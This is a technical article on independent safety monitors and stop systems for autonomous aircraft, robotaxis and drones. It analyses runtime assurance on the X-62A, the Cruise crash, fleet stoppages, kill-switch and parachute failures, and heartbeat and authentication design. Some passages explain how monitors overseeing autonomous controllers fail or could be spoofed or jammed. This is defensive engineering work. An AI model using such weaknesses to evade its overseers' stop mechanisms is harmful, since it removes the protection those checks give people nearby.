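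A safety trip takes all control away at once, which can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the same aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began immediately. It then calculates a safety margin for the aircraft's current state *x*:

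*h*ᵢ(*x*) = the smaller of *h*ᵦ at time *T* and the lowest value of *h* between now and *T*

Here *h* measures how far the simulated aircraft stays inside its limits, and *h*ᵦ measures how far it is inside a safe final condition when the simulation ends after *T* seconds. If the margin is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre can still save the aircraft. For example, an aircraft at 3,400 metres may be diving towards an altitude floor of 3,000 metres. If the simulated pull-up reaches its lowest point at 3,050 metres, the margin from the floor is 50 metres, not 400.

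As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's. The backup's share, *λ*, rises from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control). In a simple proportional mix, a pilot commanding 0 g and a backup commanding 3 g would produce 1.5 g at *λ* = 0.5. A record of such a flight needs the value of *λ* throughout, because the pilot and the backup can share control.

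Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. The researchers know of no earlier flight of a full-size fixed-wing aircraft with a control barrier function, the type of safety calculation that Guardrails uses. However, they were reporting on their own system, and an AI controller might find combinations of commands that a human pilot would not try.

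Newer flights have given AI agents more to do. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, using live infrared data to track a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin does not say how often a monitor or a pilot had to intervene. Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, but it gives no results for those rules. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the X-62A still flies with test pilots who can disengage the AI.

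### Towards uncrewed combat jets

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Agte and colleagues write that two of them, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, raise the question of how to prove that people can work safely with such aircraft.

Shield AI, which makes the autonomy software Hivemind, is developing a runtime-assurance layer for aircraft ranging from small drones to these jets. The layer follows the 2021 version of ASTM's F3269 standard and sits between Hivemind and the flight controls. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the company's own account, describes three stages of flight testing. In June 2025, the layer was tested on a Cessna 170 light aircraft, where it gave "Pull Up" warnings about simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind steered a remote-control aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the layer intervened to prevent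 the impact. In November, the company flew a light aircraft through four kinds of encounter with other traffic, then through a scenario with both terrain and traffic on the right, in which the safe way out was a climbing left turn.

The August flight is the most relevant to a watchdog because the autonomy software was flying and the monitor overrode it. Logan does not give the number of attempts or failures, and reports no flight on a collaborative combat aircraft. Success at low speed is weak evidence that the monitor would work on a jet, which covers far more ground while the monitor reacts and the aircraft turns. The X-62A showed that a monitor can work on a fast jet, but its safety trips hand control to a pilot. An uncrewed jet would need an automatic recovery system that can fly it safely until it lands or someone on the ground takes over.

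## Stopping a road vehicle safely

A car can recover more easily than an uncrewed jet because it can stop within seconds. But it usually stops on a road that other people are using, where it can block an ambulance or cause a crash. Designers have to decide how hard the car should brake, where it should stop, and what must happen before it moves again.

### The DARPA emergency stop

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, which were desert races for vehicles with nobody on board. Under its rules of April 2003 (DARPA, 2003), teams did not have to develop an emergency stop, because DARPA would "provide and operate the E-stop for all teams". The equipment it supplied included a radio transmitter, a receiver for the vehicle and a separate tracking unit.

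Officials could send two stop commands. A pause, which is a form of soft termination, halted the vehicle with its engine running, and the vehicle drove on when they lifted the pause. A disable command, a form of hard termination, shut off the engine and applied the brakes, which ended the run. Officials also used the pause to manage traffic. A team leader told Automation Notebook, a trade magazine, that when his vehicle caught up with another in 2005, officials paused the one in front so that his could pass.

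Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) shows how a hard stop can work without software. A motor pulled the vehicle's brake pedal through a cable, and a gas spring sat alongside the motor. If a hard stop cut the motor's power, the spring applied the brakes with enough force to stop the vehicle quickly. A person in the vehicle could also press the pedal, because the cable would buckle. It is harder to make a pause this simple, because something on board has to hold the brakes and later release them.

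DARPA later combined some of these parts. In its Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves, one receiver handled both emergency stops and position tracking. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* says this was meant to reduce the teams' work. But if that receiver fails, officials may lose the robot's position at the same moment they lose the ability to stop it.

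### What can stop a car on a public road

A radio stop needs someone to watch the vehicle and press the button. DARPA could provide that person for a race, but a company with hundreds of robotaxis does not have someone watching each one. These companies use other ways to stop their vehicles, some of which fail when the main driving software fails.

| Means of stopping | Can it act without the main driving software? | What it needs |
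|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes | An attentive person |
| Backup computer | Yes, if it has its own stopping software | A way to detect the failure, and some sensor data |
| Redundant brakes and steering | They can move the car's controls, but need commands | A working computer or a person |
| Remote assistance, as Waymo uses it | No | The main software, a network and a free operator |

A safety driver sits in the car during testing and can brake or steer at any time. This protects people only if the driver stays alert, and the safety driver in an Uber test car had stopped paying attention before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

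A backup computer follows the Simplex pattern, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has described a second computer that runs in the background and stops the car if it detects that the main one has failed. The backup needs a path to follow while it brakes. A designer could have the main computer send it a new stopping path several times a second, so that it always has a recent one. This works if the main computer suddenly stops working, but not if it keeps running and sends a path through a pedestrian it failed to detect.

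With redundant brakes and steering, if one brake controller or steering motor fails, another can carry out the same command, ideally from a separate power supply. The backup doesn't check whether the command is correct, so it offers no protection against a wrong one.

Remote assistance depends most on the main software. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote staff, in the United States and the Philippines, and that the delay averages 150 to 250 milliseconds. The staff give the driving software suggestions and do not control the car directly. If that software has crashed, it cannot act on a suggestion. The suggestion can also be wrong. Blasting News cites a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a remote operator told a Waymo to pass a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

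### The minimal risk condition

The usual goal of these systems is a minimal risk condition. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or automated system reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. An earlier version from the same year required the likelihood of a collision to be "minimised". The newer wording is more realistic, because a car stopped around a blind bend meets the definition but may still be in great danger.

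The definition also doesn't specify how good the stop has to be. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes that SAE International, which defines the standard levels of driving automation, sets no criteria for what is acceptable in a particular situation. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) therefore distinguishes the attainable condition from the expected one. Suppose a car's brakes and steering work and the shoulder beside it is empty, but its software can no longer change lanes. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the expectation makes no allowance for the automated system's own weakness.

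| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
| On the shoulder | Also the map position, and sensing to the side and rear | Hitting someone while moving over |
| At a planned place, such as a car park | Nearly all the driving functions, and enough battery | The fault getting worse on the way |

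Reaching the safest stopping places requires the most from a system that has just shown a fault. A car that loses its main computer may only be able to brake in its lane. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) treats the straight stop and the in-lane stop as the two simplest manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and tests for them. A car that can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects falls into the 2019 paper's "park vehicle" category and can look for a safer place to stop. Driving to a car park 500 metres away at 50 km/h takes 36 seconds. Driving that long would be reckless with a failed front sensor, though reasonable if only a passenger screen had failed.

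The car also needs enough charge to reach its planned stopping place. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that holiday traffic in July 2026 left Waymos stranded with failed batteries.

### Gentle and hard stops

How far a car travels before it stops depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes act, and the deceleration *a*:

Stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

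At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 metres per second, so the car covers 7 metres during a half-second delay before it starts to slow. Braking then takes another 48 metres at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, or 12 metres at a hard 8 metres per second squared.

The hard stop is 36 metres shorter, but it gives the following driver less room to stop. The last column shows the smallest gap that avoids a collision if that driver is also travelling at 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react to the brake lights, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

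| Deceleration of the automated car | Stopping distance | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 55 m | 3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 31 m | 13 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 25 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 14 metres, which is enough for the gentle stop and barely enough for the middle one. If the automated car brakes hard, the driver would hit it at about 41 km/h. Hard braking makes sense when a person is 25 metres ahead, but a gentle stop is better when a computer has failed and the road is clear. The car must still be able to steer and detect obstacles for the seven seconds a gentle stop takes. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, sets a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared in a minimal risk manoeuvre.

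The car can still be hit from behind after it has stopped. On a motorway, a driver with the same reactions travelling at 100 km/h needs 106 metres to stop, so a stationary car in a live lane just beyond a bend may be a worse hazard than one moving slowly towards the shoulder.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco and then drove on with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with the authorities afterwards, and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations.

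The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing; the robotaxi is doing 9 km/h and accelerating |
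| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the robotaxi begins to slow |
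| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The stopping formula gives a similar answer. At 8.2 metres a second, with a quarter-second delay and hard braking, the car needs 6.3 metres to stop, and it had 6.6. Almost two seconds before the Nissan and the pedestrian collided, the software had also calculated paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

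The pull-over, the car's routine for reaching a minimal risk condition, caused much of the harm that followed. It began a twentieth of a second after the first stop, and the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the three errors that Exponent found behind the car's decision to move. The software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified the part of the car that struck her, and got the car's own location wrong. It classified a frontal run-over as a side impact, and clearing the lane may be the right response to a minor side impact. The pedestrian's legs were in view of the left side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

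Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a backup computer designed to act only when the main one fails would have stayed inactive. If it had taken over anyway and classified the crash the same way, it would also have pulled over. Extra brakes would not have helped either, because the brakes worked.

A fairly crude check on the car's motion detected wheel slip and ended a manoeuvre that could have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet, even though the check did not detect her. A simple rule applied earlier, keeping the car still after any impact with a possible person until a human had looked, would have helped more. The software's errors about her position would then have mattered much less.

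Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in slightly delayed video, so a few seconds of waiting might have been enough. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise for earlier cars stranded in traffic influenced the design. Waiting blocks the road, but a lane blocked for a minute is a minor problem after a collision with a person. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put in more kinds of crash.

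### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met city officials, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that included the pull-over.

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played or tried to play this video in its meetings, planning to let the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it sent the agency one day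 and ten days after the crash. Journalists saw only a shorter video without the pull-over.

When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the DMV claimed that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators and could not establish from the computer records which video the DMV saw. It concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

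That conclusion needs some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The technical timeline is more reliable than the account of people's motives because it comes from vehicle data, although parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

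### When a whole fleet stops

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, but Waymo had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars, many of which stopped at junctions.

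Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement that Stanford CIS quotes, Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it blamed the delays on a backlog of confirmation requests.

Such a backlog forms when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. If 70 operators each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 400 cars send requests within the same minute, the last one waits almost three minutes, probably with traffic building up around it. Some of that traffic may be other robotaxis. Stanford CIS observed that stopped Waymos were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

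GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company magazine's investigation of city records, gives the fullest figures. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the substation.

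Waymo suspended its service shortly after 7 that evening, according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed it the next afternoon. The company told Smart Cities Dive that it had directed the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It has since changed the software to give cars information about regional power cuts. *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, in eWeek, reports that this should let them cross dark junctions more decisively, and that Waymo was revising its emergency plans. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but with fewer human checks on a car's decision to go, errors in the car's own picture of the junction matter more.

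Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi fleet stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars blocking the roads. A traffic officer said there were 100 or more stopped cars, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Some passengers were stranded for hours, and EVMagz reports that some of the cars were on elevated highways.

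Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network, but Baidu had given no official cause when EVMagz reported the event. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped ones. If a network fault was to blame, every car may have responded correctly by its own rules, but because the fault was shared, a fallback meant for one broken car created a hundred obstacles at once.

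### What the rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. The UN sent Regulation No. 185 to governments on 30 July 2026. They have six months to object, so it is not yet in force.

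Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes a broad standard, under which an automated system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests.

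The UN's term for the fallback is "mitigated risk condition". In the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Acceptable examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. Under this guidance, a manufacturer could let the main driving software carry out the stop if the approval authority accepts its safety case.

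In an April 2026 comment on the text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe location, which the regulation does not define. A robotaxi that stalled in the middle of a junction could therefore count as a success under that heading, although a resulting crash might have to be reported under another.

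National rules are at different stages:

- **United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which regulators wrote mainly for human drivers and which set no general requirement for an automated fallback. In January 2026, the American representative announced a plan to put the draft global regulation out for public comment. California requires driverless cars to meet SAE's level 4 or 5, and both levels include reaching a minimal risk condition without human help. The levels describe what a system can do and do not require a separate computer to do it.
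- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver and leaves the technical detail to later regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027. The Act itself does not prescribe an independent fallback.
- **China.** The country's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. The record of her remarks does not mention independence. A voluntary national standard from 2024, GB/T 44721, already covers automated driving systems in general.

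Older brake rules are stricter about independence. American and UN standards require a car to keep some braking ability after a leak in one hydraulic circuit, which is why cars have two. Those standards assume a driver is there to press the pedal.

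## How independent stop systems fail

A backup stop system helps only if it still works when the primary system fails. Something has to detect the danger and issue a command, the command has to reach the vehicle, a mechanism has to carry it out, and the vehicle has to end up in a safe state. Drone accidents have exposed weaknesses at each of these steps, although investigators could not always establish which part failed.

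### Noticing too late

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), mainly concerns a crash at Goodwood Aerodrome, but it also summarises an accident with a DJI Matrice M600, a commercial drone. After a "GPS Compass" error, the M600 reverted to manual flight. The pilot sent a "return to home" command, but the drone did not respond, and it was out of sight by the time the pilot realised this. It drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house.

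The pilot and the automatic return should have backed each other up. But the automatic return was unavailable in manual flight, and the pilot noticed too late to fly the drone home by hand. The AAIB recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, require commercial operators to practise emergencies routinely and to explain how their pilots would stay competent at manual flying.

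### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its radio link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the helicopter's program should have returned it to base, but it flew north-west instead. Operators regained control after switching to another ground control station. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that by then the helicopter had flown about 23 miles (37 km) and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington.

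The automatic return was meant to work without the radio, but it still depended on software. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The Navy's statement does not explain the anomaly, so it is unclear whether the software never issued the return command or issued it but did not follow it.

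The Navy restricted the Fire Scout's operations and modified its software. These changes may have fixed the known fault, but a separate monitor could also have caught faults that nobody had found yet. At 100 knots, a helicopter takes 12 minutes to fly 20 nautical miles. In that time, a monitor could easily detect that the distance to base was growing when it should have been shrinking, and send its own return command.

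A second radio link would not necessarily have helped. The Pentagon's test office found in 2011 that the Fire Scout's primary and secondary links both dropped out unexpectedly, according to UAS Vision. The admiral in charge of the programme told Breaking Defense (2011) that the Navy had corrected the problems early in the deployment that the office assessed. He also objected to counting a five-hour mission as failed because of a five-minute dropout. That is a fair point about mission success, but a stop command delayed by five minutes would arrive too late, because a helicopter flying at 100 knots would travel more than 15 km in that time.

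### The Alauda kill switch

The Alauda Airspeeder was a 95-kilogram electric quadcopter, a scale version of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019, it flew a demonstration for about 200 guests at Goodwood, in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, it stopped responding to the pilot. A colleague beside him tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It crashed in a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

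The kill switch had its own battery, radio frequency and control electronics, but it worked by opening a relay in the flight controller's power supply, and both systems' circuit boards sat in one box. The operator had taken that box from a second Airspeeder, which had landed hard the day before, and had not inspected the electronics since. A knock, strong vibration or a fault at the relay could therefore affect both systems, which made them vulnerable to common-cause failure.

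The operator had wired the relay as "normally closed", so it supplied power to the flight controller unless the kill switch opened it. This kept a broken kill switch from bringing down a working aircraft, but it also meant there was no sign that the switch was broken. The radio link carried messages only from the ground to the aircraft, so the crew could not tell whether the kill switch was still in radio contact.

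The kill switch passed its check before take-off. The day before, the crew had carried the box around the edge of the flight area to test radio reception, but they measured only the flight-control link. The box was also outside the aircraft, where the aluminium frame could not weaken the signal.

The AAIB could not establish why the pilot lost control, partly because the aircraft had no flight recorder. In the wreckage, the relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch's board. Once investigators reattached them, the switch worked in every test. The stop command may therefore never have reached the aircraft, or it may have reached a board that could no longer open the relay.

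Even a working kill switch would have left the crew very little time. If the link failed, the pilot had to repeat "DARK" over the radio while the spotters checked for people nearby. He then had to try to regain contact before repeating "kill". A spotter then had to type a command into a laptop. The table shows how long this could take if the aircraft was 20 metres up, at the edge of the display area and flying straight towards the spectators. A safety buffer extended 45 metres from that edge, and the viewing platform was another 30 metres beyond it.

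| Speed | Distance covered while falling | Time to cut power and stay in the buffer | Time to cut power and miss the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (the CAA's limit) | 22 m | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s (the speed in the operator's safety case) | 34 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 m/s (the highest speed on the day) | 50 m | None | 1.0 s |

The AAIB considered it safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the radio link failed. It would also have preferred a "normally open" relay, which keeps the flight controller powered only while the kill switch is working. A failed kill switch would then have brought the aircraft down inside an area clear of people. But that area was too small for the speeds the pilot flew, so the automatic cut-off would also have needed an enforced speed limit.

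Most of the AAIB's 15 recommendations went to the CAA. They include requiring radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link, setting a minimum standard for those systems, and publishing guidance on safety areas that accounts for reaction times.

### The Matternet parachute

On 9 May 2019, a Matternet M2 drone was flying back to the University Hospital of Zurich after delivering blood samples for Swiss Post. About a minute after take-off, its flight termination system stopped the motors and released a parachute. The line connecting the parachute to the drone broke, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where children were playing. Nobody was hurt. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board published its findings in 2023 in *Final Report No. 2390*.

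The parachute left its container and opened, but the jerk pulled the line against a sharp metal edge where it was attached, which cut the line and released the drone. An ASTM standard published eight months earlier, F3322, already required that sharp edges not damage these lines. According to DroneDJ, Matternet said it had never seen such a failure in testing or commercial service, so its earlier tests had evidently not reproduced the conditions that cut this line.

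The parachute was also not fully independent, because the flight controller decided when to release it. The controller had three inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation, but its software could use only two of them. When strong vibrations made those two units' readings differ, the software could not tell which was wrong. It treated the difference as a failure and ended the flight. With all three units, it could have looked for a reading that differed from the other two and perhaps kept control for longer.

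The drone was already swinging violently, so ending the flight may have been reasonable. The STSB could not identify the source of the vibrations but thought a bird strike or a damaged propeller was most likely. The flight director on the ground could not see the vibrations in his data and had no reason to step in.

A week before the crash, the flight controller's manufacturer had recommended in an internet forum using all three units, but the notice did not yet cover the controller in this drone. The STSB recommended that the Swiss aviation office require operators of higher-risk flights to follow such notices, and that it ensure parachutes can withstand the load.

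Matternet removed the sharp edges, protected the line with steel and added a second line. It also changed the software to compare the two inertial units that have vibration damping. This should prevent some false disagreements, but comparing two units still can't show which one is wrong.

### When the safe state is dangerous

The drone could have seriously injured someone even if the line had held. Its energy on landing depends on its mass *m* and speed *v*:

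*E* = ½*mv*²

A fully loaded M2 weighs 13.2 kilograms and descends under its parachute at up to 5 metres a second, so it can hit the ground with up to 165 joules of energy. The empty drone would have landed with about 118 joules. Many regulators use 80 joules as the limit for fatal injuries, and a 2021 US rule sets limits of about 15 and 34 joules for different kinds of flight over people. The parachute would still have greatly reduced the impact energy, because an empty drone falling 100 metres without one could hit the ground with almost 11,000 joules, ignoring drag. The STSB recommended reducing the landing energy until it no longer posed a risk of serious injury.

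People on the ground also need a warning. The drone had an alarm, but neither the children nor their two teachers, about 50 metres away, heard it. Matternet later fitted a louder one.

A stop system can also work as designed but end a flight unnecessarily. On 25 January 2019, an almost identical drone came down by parachute on Lake Zurich after a probable short circuit cut power to its satellite navigation. International Post Corporation's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) reports that the safety mechanisms worked flawlessly. The STSB later noted that the drone was still stable, so a powered landing might have been possible. It recommended trying to end the flight in a controlled way before releasing the parachute.

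When the Airspeeder lost its control link, it held its last throttle setting and levelled itself, which the operator thought better than letting it drop. The pilot had lost contact in a climb, so the aircraft kept climbing. The same response might have worked if he had lost contact in a slow descent and regained it within seconds. A response that suits one emergency can be harmful in another. Pulling over was similarly harmful when Cruise's robotaxi did it with a pedestrian underneath.

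### False positions and forged commands

An attacker can also cause some of these failures. A false satellite signal can mislead both the autonomy engine and the watchdog, even if each has its own receiver. The watchdog can check its satellite position against a ground radar track, motion measured by an inertial unit, or landmarks in a camera image.

None of these is perfect, so the designer has to decide how much disagreement to allow. An inertial unit with an uncorrected error of 0.01 metres per second squared will be off by 18 metres after one minute and 72 metres after two. A watchdog that compared positions over two minutes and allowed only 20 metres of disagreement would end good flights. A limit of 100 metres would avoid those stops, but a false signal could then move the drone almost 100 metres before the watchdog reacted, so the designer would have to add that distance to the safety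 margin at the boundary. A third source can help here too, as it could have on the Matternet drone, because the watchdog can then use the two that agree.

The stop channel has to resist forged commands. One common defence is a secret key shared by the ground station and the vehicle. For each command, the ground station uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a running number. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker has almost no chance of producing the right code. Resending a recorded command also fails, because the vehicle accepts each running number only once.

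This protection can also block a genuine stop. If staff load the wrong key before a flight, the drone will reject every command they send, so they need to send an authenticated test message before take-off. It also makes sense to protect some commands more strictly than others. A forged order to loiter wastes a few minutes, while a forged permission to resume or a forged new boundary could send the drone into other traffic. A range could therefore let any of several people order a loiter but require two of them to approve a wider boundary. A command to cut the engine also needs strict protection, because a forged one could drop the drone on someone.

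### Stopping when the heartbeat is lost

Authentication does not protect against jamming, since the vehicle cannot check a message it never receives. The usual defence is for the ground station to send a regular "continue" message, called a heartbeat, and for the vehicle to stop if the messages cease. A jammer can then stop the vehicle but cannot keep it moving by blocking the stop command. The AAIB's proposal to cut the Airspeeder's power if the link is lost follows the same principle.

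Several details decide whether a heartbeat works:

- The watchdog should check the heartbeat, because a frozen autonomy engine cannot respond to its absence.
- Each message needs a code and a running number, or an attacker could replay old messages to keep the vehicle going.
- The ground station should send the message only while its safety software is working and a safety officer is present. If a separate circuit sends it automatically, the heartbeat will continue after the safety software has crashed.
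- The vehicle should reply, so that staff learn of a broken stop channel before they need it. The Airspeeder's crew had no such reply.

With any check for a lost link, a shorter wait before the vehicle reacts causes more needless stops. Two Fire Scouts flew 435 hours from one ship during the deployment that the Pentagon's test office criticised. If each had lost its link once every five flight hours, a short heartbeat limit would have caused 87 stops.

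The harm from those stops depends on the response. The 87 dropouts would mean 87 crashes if losing the heartbeat cut the engine, but they would only use some fuel and time if it made the aircraft loiter until the link returned. Designers can therefore combine a short wait for a mild response with a longer wait for a stronger one. A drone might loiter after two seconds, fly to a recovery area after a minute and land there when its battery runs low. Hard termination would happen only if the drone left its route or approached the edge of the range.

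This gentler sequence does not suit every vehicle. The Airspeeder had no satellite navigation and could not hold its position or fly home, so cutting the power was its only quick way to stop. A robotaxi should pull over if it can do so safely, because a jammer beside a motorway could otherwise stop cars in live lanes. A heartbeat shared by a whole fleet would also risk a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

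### Testing a function that nobody uses

A heartbeat with a reply tests the radio every second, but it doesn't test the relay or parachute at the end of the chain. A drone pilot notices a motor failure immediately, but a failed parachute release has no visible effect until someone needs the parachute. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and finding one requires scheduled tests.

Suppose a stop system fails at a constant rate *r*, and staff test it at intervals of *T* and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that the system is dead is zero. It then grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches *rT* just before the next test. An emergency is equally likely at any moment in between, so the average chance that the system is dead when needed is half the final value:

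Chance of a dead system ≈ *rT*/2

A kill switch that fails once in 2,000 flight hours on average has a failure rate *r* of 0.0005 per hour. If staff test it every 100 hours, the average chance that it won't work in an emergency is 0.0005 × 100/2, or 2.5%, which is about one emergency in 40. Testing it before every half-hour flight reduces this to about one in 8,000. The formula, *rT*/2, where *T* is the time between tests, is accurate only while *rT* is well below 1. It also assumes that a test finds every fault and causes none, and that the emergency does not disable the switch.

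Real tests miss some faults, and those faults can account for most of the risk. Suppose the check before each flight can detect 80% of the possible failures, and nothing detects the other 20% during the drone's life of 1,000 flight hours. The detectable failures contribute about 0.01% to the average chance of a dead system. The others contribute 0.2 × 0.0005 × 1,000/2, or 5%. Repeating the same check more often would barely reduce the total. The staff would need a different test, such as a full parachute release under load, and might have to do it on sample drones because it takes time and can damage the equipment.

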